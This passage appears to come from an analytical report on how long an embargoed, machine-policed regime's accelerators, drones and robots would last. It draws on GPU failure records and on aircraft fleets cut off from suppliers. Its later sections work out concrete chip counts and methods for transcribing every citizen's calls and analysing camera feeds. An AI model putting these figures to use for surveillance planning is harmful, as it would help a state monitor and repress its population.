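The operators also replaced two H100s, or about 0.8 per cent a year, both with memory errors that the GPU could no longer work around. An H100 on Delta had an uncorrectable memory error about once in ten years of running, compared with once in 32 years for an A100. The H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and Delta's A100s have 40, but both have 512 spare rows to replace faulty ones. Row replacement failed eight times on H100s and never on A100s. The rest of the H100 was more reliable than the rest of the A100, which Cui and colleagues attribute to tighter packaging and improved drivers.

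HBM was also the top cause of interruptions in Meta's later run. It is therefore the part of an accelerator that currently causes the most trouble, and only three companies can supply it.

In the Delta study, Cui and colleagues also calculate that a month-long job using all 608 H100s would need 5 per cent more GPUs in reserve. This is not a loss rate, because the spares would cover for servers that are out of action for about two hours at a time, and nearly all of the affected GPUs would return to service.

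Delta's replacement rates are best treated as a lower limit. They leave out the testing phase, when the operators weeded out bad hardware, and they come from chips that run under mild conditions. Liquid cooling keeps the chips at around 40°C on average, and the A100s were busy only 51 per cent of the time and the H100s 41 per cent. The rates are also uncertain because they rest on only six replaced GPUs. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent for the A100s, and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s.

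Kokolis and colleagues studied two of Meta's research clusters, which were busier, over eleven months. One had about 16,000 A100s and the other about 8,000, and both were more than 80 per cent occupied. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller 2.34, including network and file-system failures. The larger cluster's rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 during the year. A few servers with bad network links raised it for a while. New automatic health checks also raised the recorded rate by catching faults that had gone unnoticed.

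Kokolis and colleagues found that engineers swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger of two clusters as on the smaller one. They suggest that the larger cluster's workloads may have put more strain on the GPUs. Both clusters had the same kind of GPU, server design and owner, so any estimate of the loss rate for a regime's stock has to allow at least a threefold range for how the regime uses it.

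### Six years in a supercomputer

The Delta and Meta records end before the chips grow old. The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that reanalyses Titan's logs, counts 19,319 GPUs. The first serious failure was falling off the bus for 1,127 of them and a double-bit memory error for 3,093, so about 22 per cent had at least one serious failure. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) gives the record's length as more than six years. Spread over six years, those failures come to about 4 per cent a year, or 1 per cent for the off-the-bus failures alone. This conversion is rough because GPUs installed later had less time to fail.

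Many of those GPUs had not failed permanently. On chips of Titan's generation, an uncorrectable memory error stopped the GPU until someone reset it, whereas an A100 or H100 can often keep running. But Titan's GPUs also drew much less power than today's.

Titan also provides the best evidence on heat. Its GPUs sat in stacked cages, and cold air entered at the bottom. Goedecke, a software engineer, reads the survival rates off a published chart in the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. In the bottom cage, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent were still working in the coolest positions of that cage, and over 60 per cent in the warmest. The cool positions therefore lost at most 1.7 per cent a year and the warm ones at most about 8 per cent.

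GPUs in the warm positions seem to have failed faster as they aged. If 95 per cent of them also lasted three years and 60 per cent survived to the end, about 14 per cent of those remaining failed each year in the second half. Such late wear-out would hit a regime when its stock was already shrinking. This inference is shaky because operators replaced some of Titan's GPUs before they failed, which the original analysis tries to correct for, and because researchers believe that the old and new batches failed in different ways.

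Titan's successor, Summit, ran from 2018 to 2024 with more than 27,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge bought another 27,000 to replace them, so most of them probably didn't fail within three years. This isn't enough to estimate a loss rate, because the laboratory could have replaced thousands from spares or small orders, which would be harder to spot.

### Does a data-centre GPU last only three years?

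The shortest estimate in circulation is that GPUs in cloud data centres, which are busy 60 to 70 per cent of the time, usually last one to two years and three at most. It comes from a person described as a principal AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and an investor posted it on social media. Shilov reported the remark but warned that Tom's Hardware could not verify who had made it. He found it plausible because modern accelerators give off so much heat.

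Goedecke thinks the remark came from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, and so rewards them for sounding certain. He adds that someone who knew Google's real failure rate would presumably have quoted it. The Delta record also counts against the claim. If half of all GPUs failed within two years, Delta would have lost about 256 of its 448 A100s during the study, but it lost four. Delta's chips were somewhat less busy than the architect's, at 51 per cent compared with 60 or 70 per cent, but that can hardly explain so few failures.

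Evidence from cloud companies also shows that accelerators can work for much longer than three years, but not what share of them do. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, claimed that it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of those servers had been in use for about five years. But AWS can keep a server for years while replacing the GPUs inside it, and Goedecke wonders whether it has a store of unused ones. Google has said that some of its own accelerators, called TPUs, still run at full use after eight years, but nobody outside Google knows how many from the same batch have failed.

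Some of the confusion about how long chips last comes from accounting. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation, and investors disagree about how many years companies should assume. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), a Fortune article, reports both sides. The investor Michael Burry estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips stay useful. Analysts at Alpine Macro, a research firm, reply that better software has made the A100 chip two to three times as fast as at launch, and that running finished models rarely requires the newest hardware.

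That dispute is about when a chip stops being worth its electricity. By Goedecke's figures, a newer Nvidia B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times the work, so a company short of electricity should replace working A100s with B100s. Oak Ridge shut down Titan for this kind of reason while it could still run. An embargoed regime can't buy the B100, so it would keep its A100s going as long as it had the electricity. Even if Burry is right about the accounts, the regime's chips would not fail any sooner.

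### A low, middle and high loss rate

No published record measures permanent losses in a large stock of accelerators whose owner has no access to the maker. The estimates below therefore combine the records above with some judgement, and apply to roughly the first five years after early testing.

**The low estimate is 1 per cent a year.** This fits a regime with well-cooled, moderately used chips and good technicians. Delta's replacement rates were 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, and rounding up allows for the small numbers involved and for the regime's lack of help from Nvidia.

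**The middle estimate is 3 per cent a year.** Most regimes would use their chips more heavily than a university does. If heavy use triples the replacement rate, as it may have done at Meta, Delta's figures rise to between 1.1 and 2.5 per cent. Some faults that a vendor would have repaired would also become losses, which raises the estimate to about 3 per cent. A much higher middle estimate would be hard to defend, because Titan's 4 per cent includes many GPUs that could be put back into service.

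**The high estimate is that 10 per cent of chips fail each year.** The Llama 3 training run would have lost chips at this rate if every GPU and HBM fault had destroyed one. The rate is also close to the losses in the warmest positions of Titan's bottom cage. It fits a regime with hot server rooms, heavy use and poor maintenance, or one whose chips are already old.

One record could justify an even higher figure. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one to two GPU failures a week while BLOOM, an open language model, was being trained on 384 GPUs. If every failure had been permanent, the cluster would have lost 14 to 27 per cent of its GPUs a year. But this was a single small cluster, and the survey does not report how many of the failed GPUs were beyond repair.

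A regime could move towards the low rate by using its chips less heavily. If it has more chips than it needs, it could run each of them at a steady, moderate load. Switching them on and off would be a poor way to reduce use, because every cycle of heating and cooling strains the solder.

Cooling may matter even more. In Titan's bottom cage, losses were almost five times as high in the warmest positions as in the coolest, although part of that gap may have had other causes. The survey also links hot server rooms to memory errors and to faults in the connections between GPUs. Modern GPUs slow down when they get hot, which protects them to some extent. Meta's slowed by 1 to 2 per cent around midday. A regime in a hot country that lost its cooling equipment, or the electricity to run it, would have to run its chips more slowly or accept that they would wear out sooner.

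How many chips are lost to faults depends on the technicians' skill. Meta's engineers warn that people commonly blame the wrong component, so inexperienced technicians could scrap good GPUs because of a bad cable. Skilled technicians can also reuse damaged chips. For example, a GPU that can no longer exchange data with its neighbours may still run a small model by itself.

*Oobleck* (2025) goes further and proposes accelerators designed to keep working at reduced speed after a fault. In its model, a data centre whose chips lost half their performance at each fault would need to buy 50 per cent fewer replacements. Today's accelerators lack that design, so a regime could only imitate it crudely, by sorting its damaged chips and giving them easier jobs.

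For a regime with competent staff and ordinary cooling, 3 per cent is the best starting point. The hypothetical regime that ran short 4.8 years after a ban was losing chips at the high rate. At the middle rate it would last almost 17 years, provided its chips did not start to wear out first. That is a big assumption, because even the oldest A100s are only about six years old.

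## What happens to drones, robots and aircraft when spare parts stop?

A loss rate of 3 per cent a year is reasonable for a regime's accelerator chips, but it would be much too low for the machines that follow and arrest people. The chips stay still in a cool building, whereas a patrol drone vibrates, lands hard and flies through dust and rain, and people sometimes try to bring it down.

The closest cases to a robotic police force cut off from its suppliers are fleets of aircraft with human crews: the Afghan Air Force in 2021, Iran's F-14 fighters after 1979 and Russia's airlines since 2022.

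### Wear, crashes and gunfire

A small drone has four or more electric motors, which turn its propellers thousands of times a minute on bearings a few millimetres across. Grit and moisture wear those bearings. A worn bearing makes the motor run hot and the frame shake, which disturbs the sensors that keep the drone level. A new motor costs little, but an ordinary four-propeller drone can't fly properly if one motor fails.

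Batteries wear out even faster. DJI rates the battery of its Matrice 400, a large drone for police and industry launched in 2025, for up to 400 charging cycles. A drone that used four full charges a day would wear out such a battery in 100 days and need three or four a year. Lithium-ion cells also lose capacity in storage. Battery University, a teaching site run by a maker of battery testers, estimates that a cell stored at 25°C loses about 20 per cent of its capacity in a year if fully charged, but only about 4 per cent if stored at 40 per cent charge. At 40°C the losses are 35 and 15 per cent. A regime could therefore keep spare batteries for several years if it stored them partly charged in a cool warehouse.

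Even rare crashes add up because drones fly so often. To illustrate with invented rates, if a drone flies four times a day and one flight in 1,000 destroys it, its chance of surviving a year's 1,460 flights is 0.999^1,460, or about 23 per cent. The fleet's annual loss rate is therefore 77 per cent. With one loss in 10,000 flights, the annual rate falls to 14 per cent, still more than four times the middle estimate for accelerators.

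Losses are far higher in war. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that small four-propeller drones in Ukraine survived about three flights on average in the first months of the 2022 invasion. In February 2025 it reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones, which a pilot steers by video link, failed to reach their targets. Ukraine uses these drones as ammunition and planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025. Large drones are also shot down. The Houthis in Yemen destroyed seven American Reapers, worth about $30 million each, in under six weeks in spring 2025.

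Police drones would last much longer over a city whose people have no guns or radio jammers. But the regime would lose drones much faster if a revolt began, which is when it would need them most.

Walking robots have the shortest service record. Their makers advertise how long a charge lasts (about two hours for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree) but seldom how many years the robot lasts. One of the few detailed accounts is a November 2025 report from the American company Figure, whose Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet metal at a BMW factory in South Carolina. It said they ran for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months. A police robot on duty 12 hours a day would pass 1,250 hours in 15 weeks. The forearm, where motors and moving cables share a tight space, failed most often. Figure then retired the model for a newer one, so the trial didn't show how long the robots could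 have kept working.

Factory arms last much longer, and the International Federation of Robotics assumes a service life of 12 years in its statistics. But an arm stands on a fixed base and repeats the same movements, while a walking robot jolts its gears at every step and sometimes falls over.

### The Afghan Air Force loses its mechanics

In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops and contractors from Afghanistan. Contractors paid by Washington then did most of the maintenance on six of the Afghan Air Force's seven types of aircraft. *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), reports that in March 2020 Afghans did 95 per cent of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter they knew well. They did 40 per cent on two kinds of light Cessna and 30 per cent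 or less on the other four types. Contractors did all the maintenance on one of those four, the American UH-60 Black Hawk.

Between April and June 2021, the number of contract mechanics working for the Afghan air force fell from 409 to 101, excluding those working on the Mi-17. The number of Black Hawk contractors fell from 198 to 56, and the air force had no Afghan mechanics certified at the two higher skill levels for that helicopter. The Black Hawks' readiness rate, roughly the share fit to fly, fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June, according to SIGAR's July quarterly report (2021).

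The missing contractors explain only part of the drop. Readiness of the AC-208, an armed Cessna, fell from 93 to 63 per cent in the same month, although the air force had more than enough certified Afghan mechanics for it at every level. There were only ten AC-208s, so the fall amounts to about three aircraft. The Taliban were attacking across the country, American air support had mostly gone, and all seven aircraft types were flying at least 25 per cent past their recommended maintenance intervals. An embargoed regime facing a revolt would have the same trouble, because it would be flying its machines hardest when wearing them out would do it the most harm.

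The Afghan security forces lost track of their supplies before they ran out of spare parts. Former Afghan officials interviewed for SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) said that American-funded contractors had controlled the stock-keeping software. Once the contractors left, Afghan staff had almost no way to look up which depot held which supplies. One former interior ministry official said that the ministry had what it needed but did not know where it was.

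The United States tried to help from a distance, with contractors advising Afghan mechanics by video and American officials setting up a parts depot in a third country. Seriously damaged aircraft had to go abroad, and in late June Afghan media reported that 25 helicopters were outside the country for repair. Sending aircraft abroad would be dangerous for a ruler on bad terms with his suppliers, because a government that has his helicopters in its workshops can keep them.

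The American choice of aircraft had made the Afghans more dependent on foreign maintenance. In 2017 American advisers expected Afghans to maintain the Mi-17 by themselves within two years. But the Pentagon was replacing it with the more complex Black Hawk, partly because Russia had annexed Crimea and partly because Russian parts were hard to get. SIGAR reports that the change pushed the expected date for self-sufficiency back to at least 2030.

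In January 2021 the advisers judged that no type of Afghan aircraft would stay effective in combat for more than a few months without contractors. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later said that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months. The government fell in August, so readiness had little time to drop further. Grounded aircraft contributed to the defeat because isolated bases ran out of ammunition and could not evacuate their wounded. SIGAR also blames the loss of American air strikes, poor leadership and collapsing morale. Many pilots flew their aircraft to neighbouring countries, according to Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*, a risk that a ruler with pilotless aircraft would not face.

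### Forty-five years of Iranian F-14s

RFE/RL's *Iran's Aging Fleet Of U.S.-Made Fighter Planes* records that Iran received 79 F-14 Tomcats from the United States before its 1979 revolution. Iran then lost skilled people and parts at almost the same time, when American contractors went home, Washington imposed an arms embargo, and the new government purged air force staff it suspected of loyalty to the Shah.

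Iran has never published how many of its F-14s could fly. Western estimates in the mid-1980s were often 15 to 20, which was probably too low, since 25 reportedly flew over Tehran together in February 1985. By early 2024 Iran was thought to have up to ten F-14s, an unknown number of them airworthy, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. A fall from 79 to ten over 45 years averages about 4.5 per cent a year. That includes the eight lost during the war with Iraq, one of which disappeared when its crew defected, according to The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*. At first, the number fit to fly on a given day fell much faster than the number Iran owned.

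Iran kept its F-14s flying by stripping some for parts, buying others on the black market and improvising local manufacture, according to Task & Purpose. The Reagan administration sold F-14 parts to Iran during the Iran-Contra affair, and dealers later bought surplus parts from the US government and resold them to Iran. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the US government had many of them shredded to keep the parts from Iran.

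Parts for Iran's F-14s were hard to smuggle because only the United States and Iran flew the aircraft. According to StrategyPage's *Iran's Ramshackle Air Force* (2006), Iran's older F-4s and F-5s were easier to supply because air forces all over the world had them and somebody usually had parts to sell. A regime that expects an embargo may therefore be better off with a widely used machine than with a more capable one that few other countries operate.

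Restoring grounded aircraft also took Iran a great deal of labour. In 1991 it took in 24 Mirage F1 fighters that Saddam Hussein had sent there to escape coalition bombing. They came without spares or maintenance equipment, and most stood outdoors for much of the next two decades. According to StrategyPage's *The Iranian Air Force Abides* (2015), Iran announced in 2013 that its technicians had spent 45,000 hours getting two of them flying again. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 11 years of one person's work per aircraft.

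Israeli drones destroyed two F-14s in June 2025. Further Israeli strikes may have destroyed the last flyable ones by March 2026, although this is unconfirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Russian airlines and the forecasts of collapse

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines had 1,290 aircraft. Foreign models made up 70 per cent of the fleet and carried 95 per cent of the traffic, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Western governments banned sales of aircraft and parts, and Boeing and Airbus stopped their technical support. Foreign leasing companies impounded 77 jets before Russia re-registered the rest and kept them.

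A year after the ban, Russian airlines were still flying Western-made jets with parts taken from older aircraft, according to *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* (Philip, 2023). Many observers had expected a steady decline. DW's *Russia's commercial airlines face a slow death* reflected that view in its headline, but explained that the airlines could slow the decline by stripping idle jets to keep domestic flights going, since they had lost most of their international routes. In June 2022 the Russian government recommended doing this so that the remaining foreign jets could fly until at least 2025. Aeroflot was soon taking parts from an Airbus A350 and several smaller Boeings and Airbuses, AviTrader reported, citing Reuters.

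Later warnings also proved too gloomy. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has an interest in showing that sanctions work, said that Russia's airline fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025). In the summer of 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 jets at the eleven largest airlines were out of service, or 19.3 per cent, compared with a normal level of about 10 per cent. Nearly a third were out of service at airlines outside the Aeroflot group, but experts told the paper that even this was "not a bad result" after so long under sanctions, as Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) reports.

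Airlines vary widely around the average. Pobeda, Aeroflot's budget carrier, was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s. The charter airline Azur Air could use only six of its 23 aircraft because of engine trouble, according to CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026). S7, the largest private carrier, had parked 33 of its 104 jets, mostly because of the Pratt & Whitney engines on its newer Airbuses.

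Those engines need periodic inspections and overhauls that S7 can no longer get abroad. By November 2024, Russian airlines had parked 34 of their 66 jets from the A320neo family, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia’s Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2024). Besides sanctions, a defect in the metal of some engine parts also contributed, because it led the manufacturer to call for extra inspections. Without access to the specialist workshops that airlines elsewhere could use, S7 had to ground the aircraft. Russia still had its own airline mechanics, so unlike Afghanistan, it first ran short of the few kinds of maintenance that only foreign workshops could do.

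Permanent losses have been modest. The Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year, Russian airlines have lost nearly 60* cites the head of the aviation agency as saying that Russian airlines retired 58 aircraft in 2024 because of accidents or repairs they could not make, and had 1,138 left. If the airlines added no planes that year, the loss rate was about 5 per cent, close to the long-run average for Iran's F-14s.

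Russian airlines get parts through third countries and use more substitutes approved in Russia. *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia's Long-Haul Passenger Planes*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that they have also had landing gear repaired in Iran. An AI-ruled state might also turn to other countries under sanctions, which have had years of practice at working around parts shortages.

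Counting parked jets misses some of the damage, because airlines can also keep flying planes that need work. Russian aircraft had 11 engine failures between 1 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, more than twice as many as in the previous two months, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance*. A few weeks of winter flying are weak evidence of a trend. But passenger traffic fell in 2025 as the fleet shrank, and airlines brought old aircraft back into service, according to Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026). Analysts quoted by CargoForwarder expect retirements to speed up in 2027 as certified parts reach the end of their permitted lives. A police state could ignore such limits more easily on drones, because they carry no one.

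### Who would repair a robotic police force?

Cannibalisation would work even better for drones than it did for airliners. In an invented example, a regime has 1,000 identical drones with ten essential parts each. Each kind of part has failed in one drone out of ten, the failures are independent, and there are no spares. A drone flies only if all ten parts work, so about 349 drones (1,000 × 0.9^10) can fly if nobody swaps parts. If mechanics strip some drones to complete others, 900 can fly.

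The scarcest part limits how many drones the regime can keep flying by swapping parts between them. If 40 per cent of the motor controllers had failed, it could fly at most 600 of its 1,000 drones, however many good motors and cameras it had. Azur Air's engines and Pobeda's full fleet suggest how much depends on one part that is hard to replace. Swapping also requires machines of the same type, so a regime that had bought a few hundred each of many models would gain much less from it.

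Small drones are also easier to repair and replace than fighters and airliners. A technician with a screwdriver and a soldering iron can replace a motor in minutes, the parts are common, and many countries can assemble a simple drone. If a repair fails, the regime loses only a machine worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. Humanoid robots are closer to aircraft, because they have dozens of joints and one maker's parts don't fit another's robots.

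But somebody has to do the repairs. In 2020 the Afghan Air Force had roughly 200 aircraft and 745 mechanics of its own, and it still relied on hundreds of foreign mechanics. A drone needs far less work than a helicopter, but a regime might have tens of thousands of drones. A ruler who replaced his soldiers because they might refuse to shoot would then depend on mechanics, who might also refuse to do their jobs. He could watch and pay a few thousand mechanics more easily than an army, but sabotage is hard to tell from incompetence.

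Machines could do some of the maintenance. Docking stations already recharge drones or change their batteries without human help. Diagnosing a damaged drone and repairing it with parts from others is much harder to automate because every broken machine is different. AI could help sooner by enabling untrained people to do repairs. SIGAR found that poor English delayed the training of Afghan mechanics, and that their basic course lasted 600 hours instead of the usual 900 or so. A model running on the regime's own accelerators could translate the manuals and guide a beginner through a repair. But it could not supply a missing bearing, and any repair robots would also wear out.

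Another state could disable the machines fastest by withdrawing its maintenance staff. The Black Hawks' readiness halved within about two months of the contractors starting to leave, whereas Russia's airlines went more than four years without official parts before twice the normal share of their jets stood idle. A ruler could avoid that risk by training local mechanics, or by buying simple drones and throwing away the broken ones. With disposable drones, he would need few mechanics but a constant supply of replacements.

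## How much hardware would the regime need, and how long would a stockpile last?

A stockpile lasts until it drops below the minimum the regime needs to stay in control, so that minimum matters as much as the loss rate. The example here is an imagined country of 10 million people, about as many as Sweden or Hungary, whose ruler wants machines to do the listening, watching and patrolling. The calculation is an illustration, and several of its inputs are assumed rather than measured.

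### Listening to everyone

Suppose each resident speaks for 30 minutes a day where the state can record it. That makes 5 million hours of speech a day, or about 208,000 simultaneous streams on average (5,000,000 / 24).

Half an hour a day is close to ordinary phone use in India. The *Indian Telecom Services Performance Indicator Report* (2026), from the national telecoms regulator, TRAI, gives an average of 1,017 call minutes per mobile subscriber a month, or about 34 a day. If that average counts each call at both ends, the state would have only half as many minutes to transcribe, but the figure probably leaves out calls made through apps.

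A speech-recognition model turns the sound into text, and the number of streams one accelerator can handle depends on how quickly the text has to appear. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 ASR* (2026) describes a downloadable model that covers 40 languages and regional variants. With this model, one H100 can transcribe 240 live streams if it processes the sound in 0.08-second pieces, and 2,400 if it uses 1.12-second pieces. *Introducing NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 ASR Streaming*, from the model-hosting company Baseten, reports only 100 streams per H100 over one common type of connection, and more over another. For recordings, which don't have to be transcribed immediately, Nvidia claims that 16 of its older A100s process the equivalent of about 54,000 live streams, or nearly 3,400 each.

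Both companies sell these services. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared 86 speech-recognition systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard* and found that the most accurate designs were not the fastest.

At 2,400 streams per chip, the regime would need 87 H100s for the average load. But people make few calls at night, and if the busiest hour has three times the average traffic, live transcription would take 260 H100s. If the regime could wait until the next day to read the calls, it could spread the work over the night and manage with about 62 A100s.

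Next, a language model has to read the transcripts. At 150 words a minute, each person produces 4,500 words a day, which is roughly 6,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model processes). The country produces 60 billion tokens a day, or about 694,000 a second. Suppose the model also writes notes one-twentieth as long as the transcripts.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from developers of free software for running models, reports that a server with eight H100s running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 could read about 52,000 tokens a second or write about 22,000. At those speeds, 119 chips could do all the reading and note-taking. But the developers measured reading and writing separately, each time assuming unlimited capacity for the other task, so that figure is close to a best case.

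*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a lower maximum of 1,376 tokens a second per chip for a related model, which raises the requirement to about 530 chips. If the model had to reply at chatbot speed, 50 tokens a second for each user, each H100 would produce only 74 tokens a second and the regime would need about 9,800 chips. But nobody is waiting for these replies, so 530 is the better estimate.

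The regime could also use weaker chips, such as the H20, which Nvidia made for China to comply with export limits. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server with eight H20s could read 16,500 tokens a second and write 5,700. At that rate, the regime would need about 385 H20s.

DeepSeek's own service provides a check on these benchmarks. It took in 608 billion tokens in 24 hours on about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The imagined regime has a tenth as much to read, which suggests it would need 180 chips. However, 56 per cent of DeepSeek's input was repeated text, for which it had already stored the results. Counting only new text raises the estimate to about 410 chips, still below the cautious benchmark.

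Listening to the whole country would therefore take about 800 H100s, which would fit in 100 servers.

The transcripts might be poor, because people in countries of this size often speak languages that the models handle badly. In Nvidia's tests, the model got about 4 per cent of words wrong in Spanish, 22 per cent in Swedish and 29 per cent in Hungarian, and it needs further training before it can transcribe Greek at all. The test recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, so slang on a bad phone line would be harder to transcribe. The regime could probably still tell what a call was about, but it would miss or confuse many names.

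### Watching everyone takes far more chips

Video can change the estimate by a factor of more than 50. The ACLU (2019), an American civil-liberties organisation, cites a 2014 industry study that found one surveillance camera for every 8.1 people in the United States. At that density the imagined country would have about 1.2 million cameras, most of them privately owned.

Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, estimates that having Google's Gemini model analyse streamed video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. The lowest rental price SemiAnalysis gives for an H100 is $1.17 an hour. If Google's price roughly covers the cost of the hardware, one H100 can process video from about 12 cameras, and 1.2 million cameras need about 105,000 chips. The conversion is crude, since Google uses its own processors and may sell the service above or below cost, but even with a large error, video would still need far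 more chips than speech.

A small program inside the camera can detect movement or compare faces with a list, and send only the relevant clips to the data centre, so the large model does not have to process hours of uneventful video. If 1 per cent of the video is sent, the requirement falls to about 1,050 chips. Adding the 800 for listening brings the total to about 1,850.

| Change to the illustration | H100s needed |
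|---|---|
| None | 1,850 |
| The large model watches all the video | 106,000 |
| The language model replies at chatbot speed | 11,100 |
| Each chip transcribes 100 streams, not 2,400 | 7,800 |
| The state records four hours of speech per person a day | 7,400 |
| Transcription waits for the night, and reading runs at LMSYS's speed | 1,240 |

The hypothetical regime that needed 60,000 accelerators was therefore extravagant. That many could have run a large model on the feeds from about 700,000 cameras day and night.

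The regime would need more chips if it used Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, so the basic system would take about 3,700 Ascend 950s, and probably more, because Huawei's software is less mature.

### Replacing 30,000 police officers

If the country had 300 police officers for every 100,000 people, it would have 30,000 in all. If each works 1,700 hours a year, about 5,800 are on duty at any moment. Robots that work 12 hours a day and spend the rest charging or in repair could match that presence with about 11,600 machines. This assumes a robot as capable as an officer, which doesn't exist, so nobody knows how much computing it would need. If every robot on duty used one accelerator in a data centre as well as its own processor, the total number of accelerators would rise from 1,850 to about 7,650.

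If the regime keeps one drone in the air for every 10,000 residents, it needs 1,000 in flight at all times. If each flight lasts 40 minutes and each drone makes nine flights a day, that requires a fleet of 4,000. At one loss in 10,000 flights, the lower of the invented crash rates used earlier, the regime would have to replace about 1,300 drones a year.

The regime would use up batteries much faster. If each battery lasted 400 charges, each drone would need about eight a year, and the fleet about 33,000 a year.

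These quantities are for policing people who mostly have no weapons. Fighting an army would take far more. If a country with a quarter of Ukraine's population used as many FPV drones per head as Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, it would need more than 3,000 a day. A regime that had doubled its police fleet to 8,000 as a precaution would use up all of them in under three days.

War would also endanger the accelerators. The 1,850 chips fit in about 230 servers, and a regime might well keep them in one building. A foreign air force could destroy them in one night, without having to get past the guards as a crowd would.

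### The life of a stock without resupply

Let *N₀* be the number of machines the regime owns when imports stop, and *M* the minimum it needs. If it loses a constant fraction *r* of the remaining machines per year, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀ e^(−rt)

Setting *N(t)* equal to *M* and solving for the time gives

T = ln(N₀ / M) / r

For a stock twice the minimum, ln 2 is about 0.69, and the result depends only on the loss rate.

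| Loss rate | Equipment that might fit | Life of a stock twice the minimum | Stock needed to last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Well-kept accelerators | 23 years | 1.35 times the minimum |
| 9% a year | Hot, heavily used accelerators | 7.7 years | 2.5 times the minimum |
| 30% a year | Patrol drones | 2.3 years | 20 times the minimum |

(Here *r* is a continuous rate. If 30 per cent of the stock is gone at the end of each year, the exact answer is 1.9 years, not 2.3. At 3 per cent the difference is negligible.)

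A stockpile's life grows with the logarithm of its size, so each doubling adds the same number of years. If a regime's drones wear out at 30 per cent a year, doubling the stock makes it last 2.3 years longer. Doubling it again adds another 2.3 years but costs twice as much as the first doubling.

The formula applies the same loss rate to spares as to machines in use, which is too pessimistic for equipment that keeps well in sealed storage. If only the *M* machines in use wear out, the regime loses *rM* a year and its spares last (N₀ − M) / rM years. A stock of twice the minimum then lasts 33 years at 3 per cent, 11 years at 9 per cent and 3.3 years at 30 per cent. To keep the drones flying for ten years, the regime would need four times the minimum rather than 20 times.

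If the regime's needs grow by a fraction *g* each year, the original formula becomes T = ln(N₀/M) / (r + g). At *r* = 3 per cent, a stock of accelerators that lasts 23 years with constant demand lasts only 5.3 years if demand grows by 10 per cent a year. Better software makes the stock last longer, because halving the number of chips a job needs has the same effect as doubling the stock. LMSYS generated up to five times as much text on its H100s by changing only how the software divided the work among them, and it published the code for anyone to use.

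Cost would hardly prevent a small regime from stockpiling accelerators. The Business Times' *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s in October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. Even at that price, a second set of 1,850 chips would cost about $210 million. A second set for the regime that watches every camera would cost about $12 billion, a large sum for a country of 10 million.

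### Where the formula fails

A constant loss rate is least plausible late in a machine's life. Suppose accelerators fail at 3 per cent a year for five years and at 15 per cent a year after that, which is close to what seems to have happened in the warm parts of the Titan supercomputer. A stock of twice the minimum would then last 8.6 years, compared with 23 years at a constant 3 per cent. Nobody has run modern accelerators for long enough to rule this out, so an estimate of 23 years is much less reliable than an estimate of five.

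The formula also applies only to machines that fail one at a time for unrelated reasons. Many could fail at once, because machines of one model share a design and machines in one building share a cooling plant and a power supply. If a bad batch of parts or a flood ruined 40 per cent of the stock on the first day, the rest would meet the regime's needs for six years at a failure rate of 3 per cent a year. If it ruined more than half, the regime would fall short immediately. Buying several models protects against design faults, but it makes it harder to repair one machine with parts from another.

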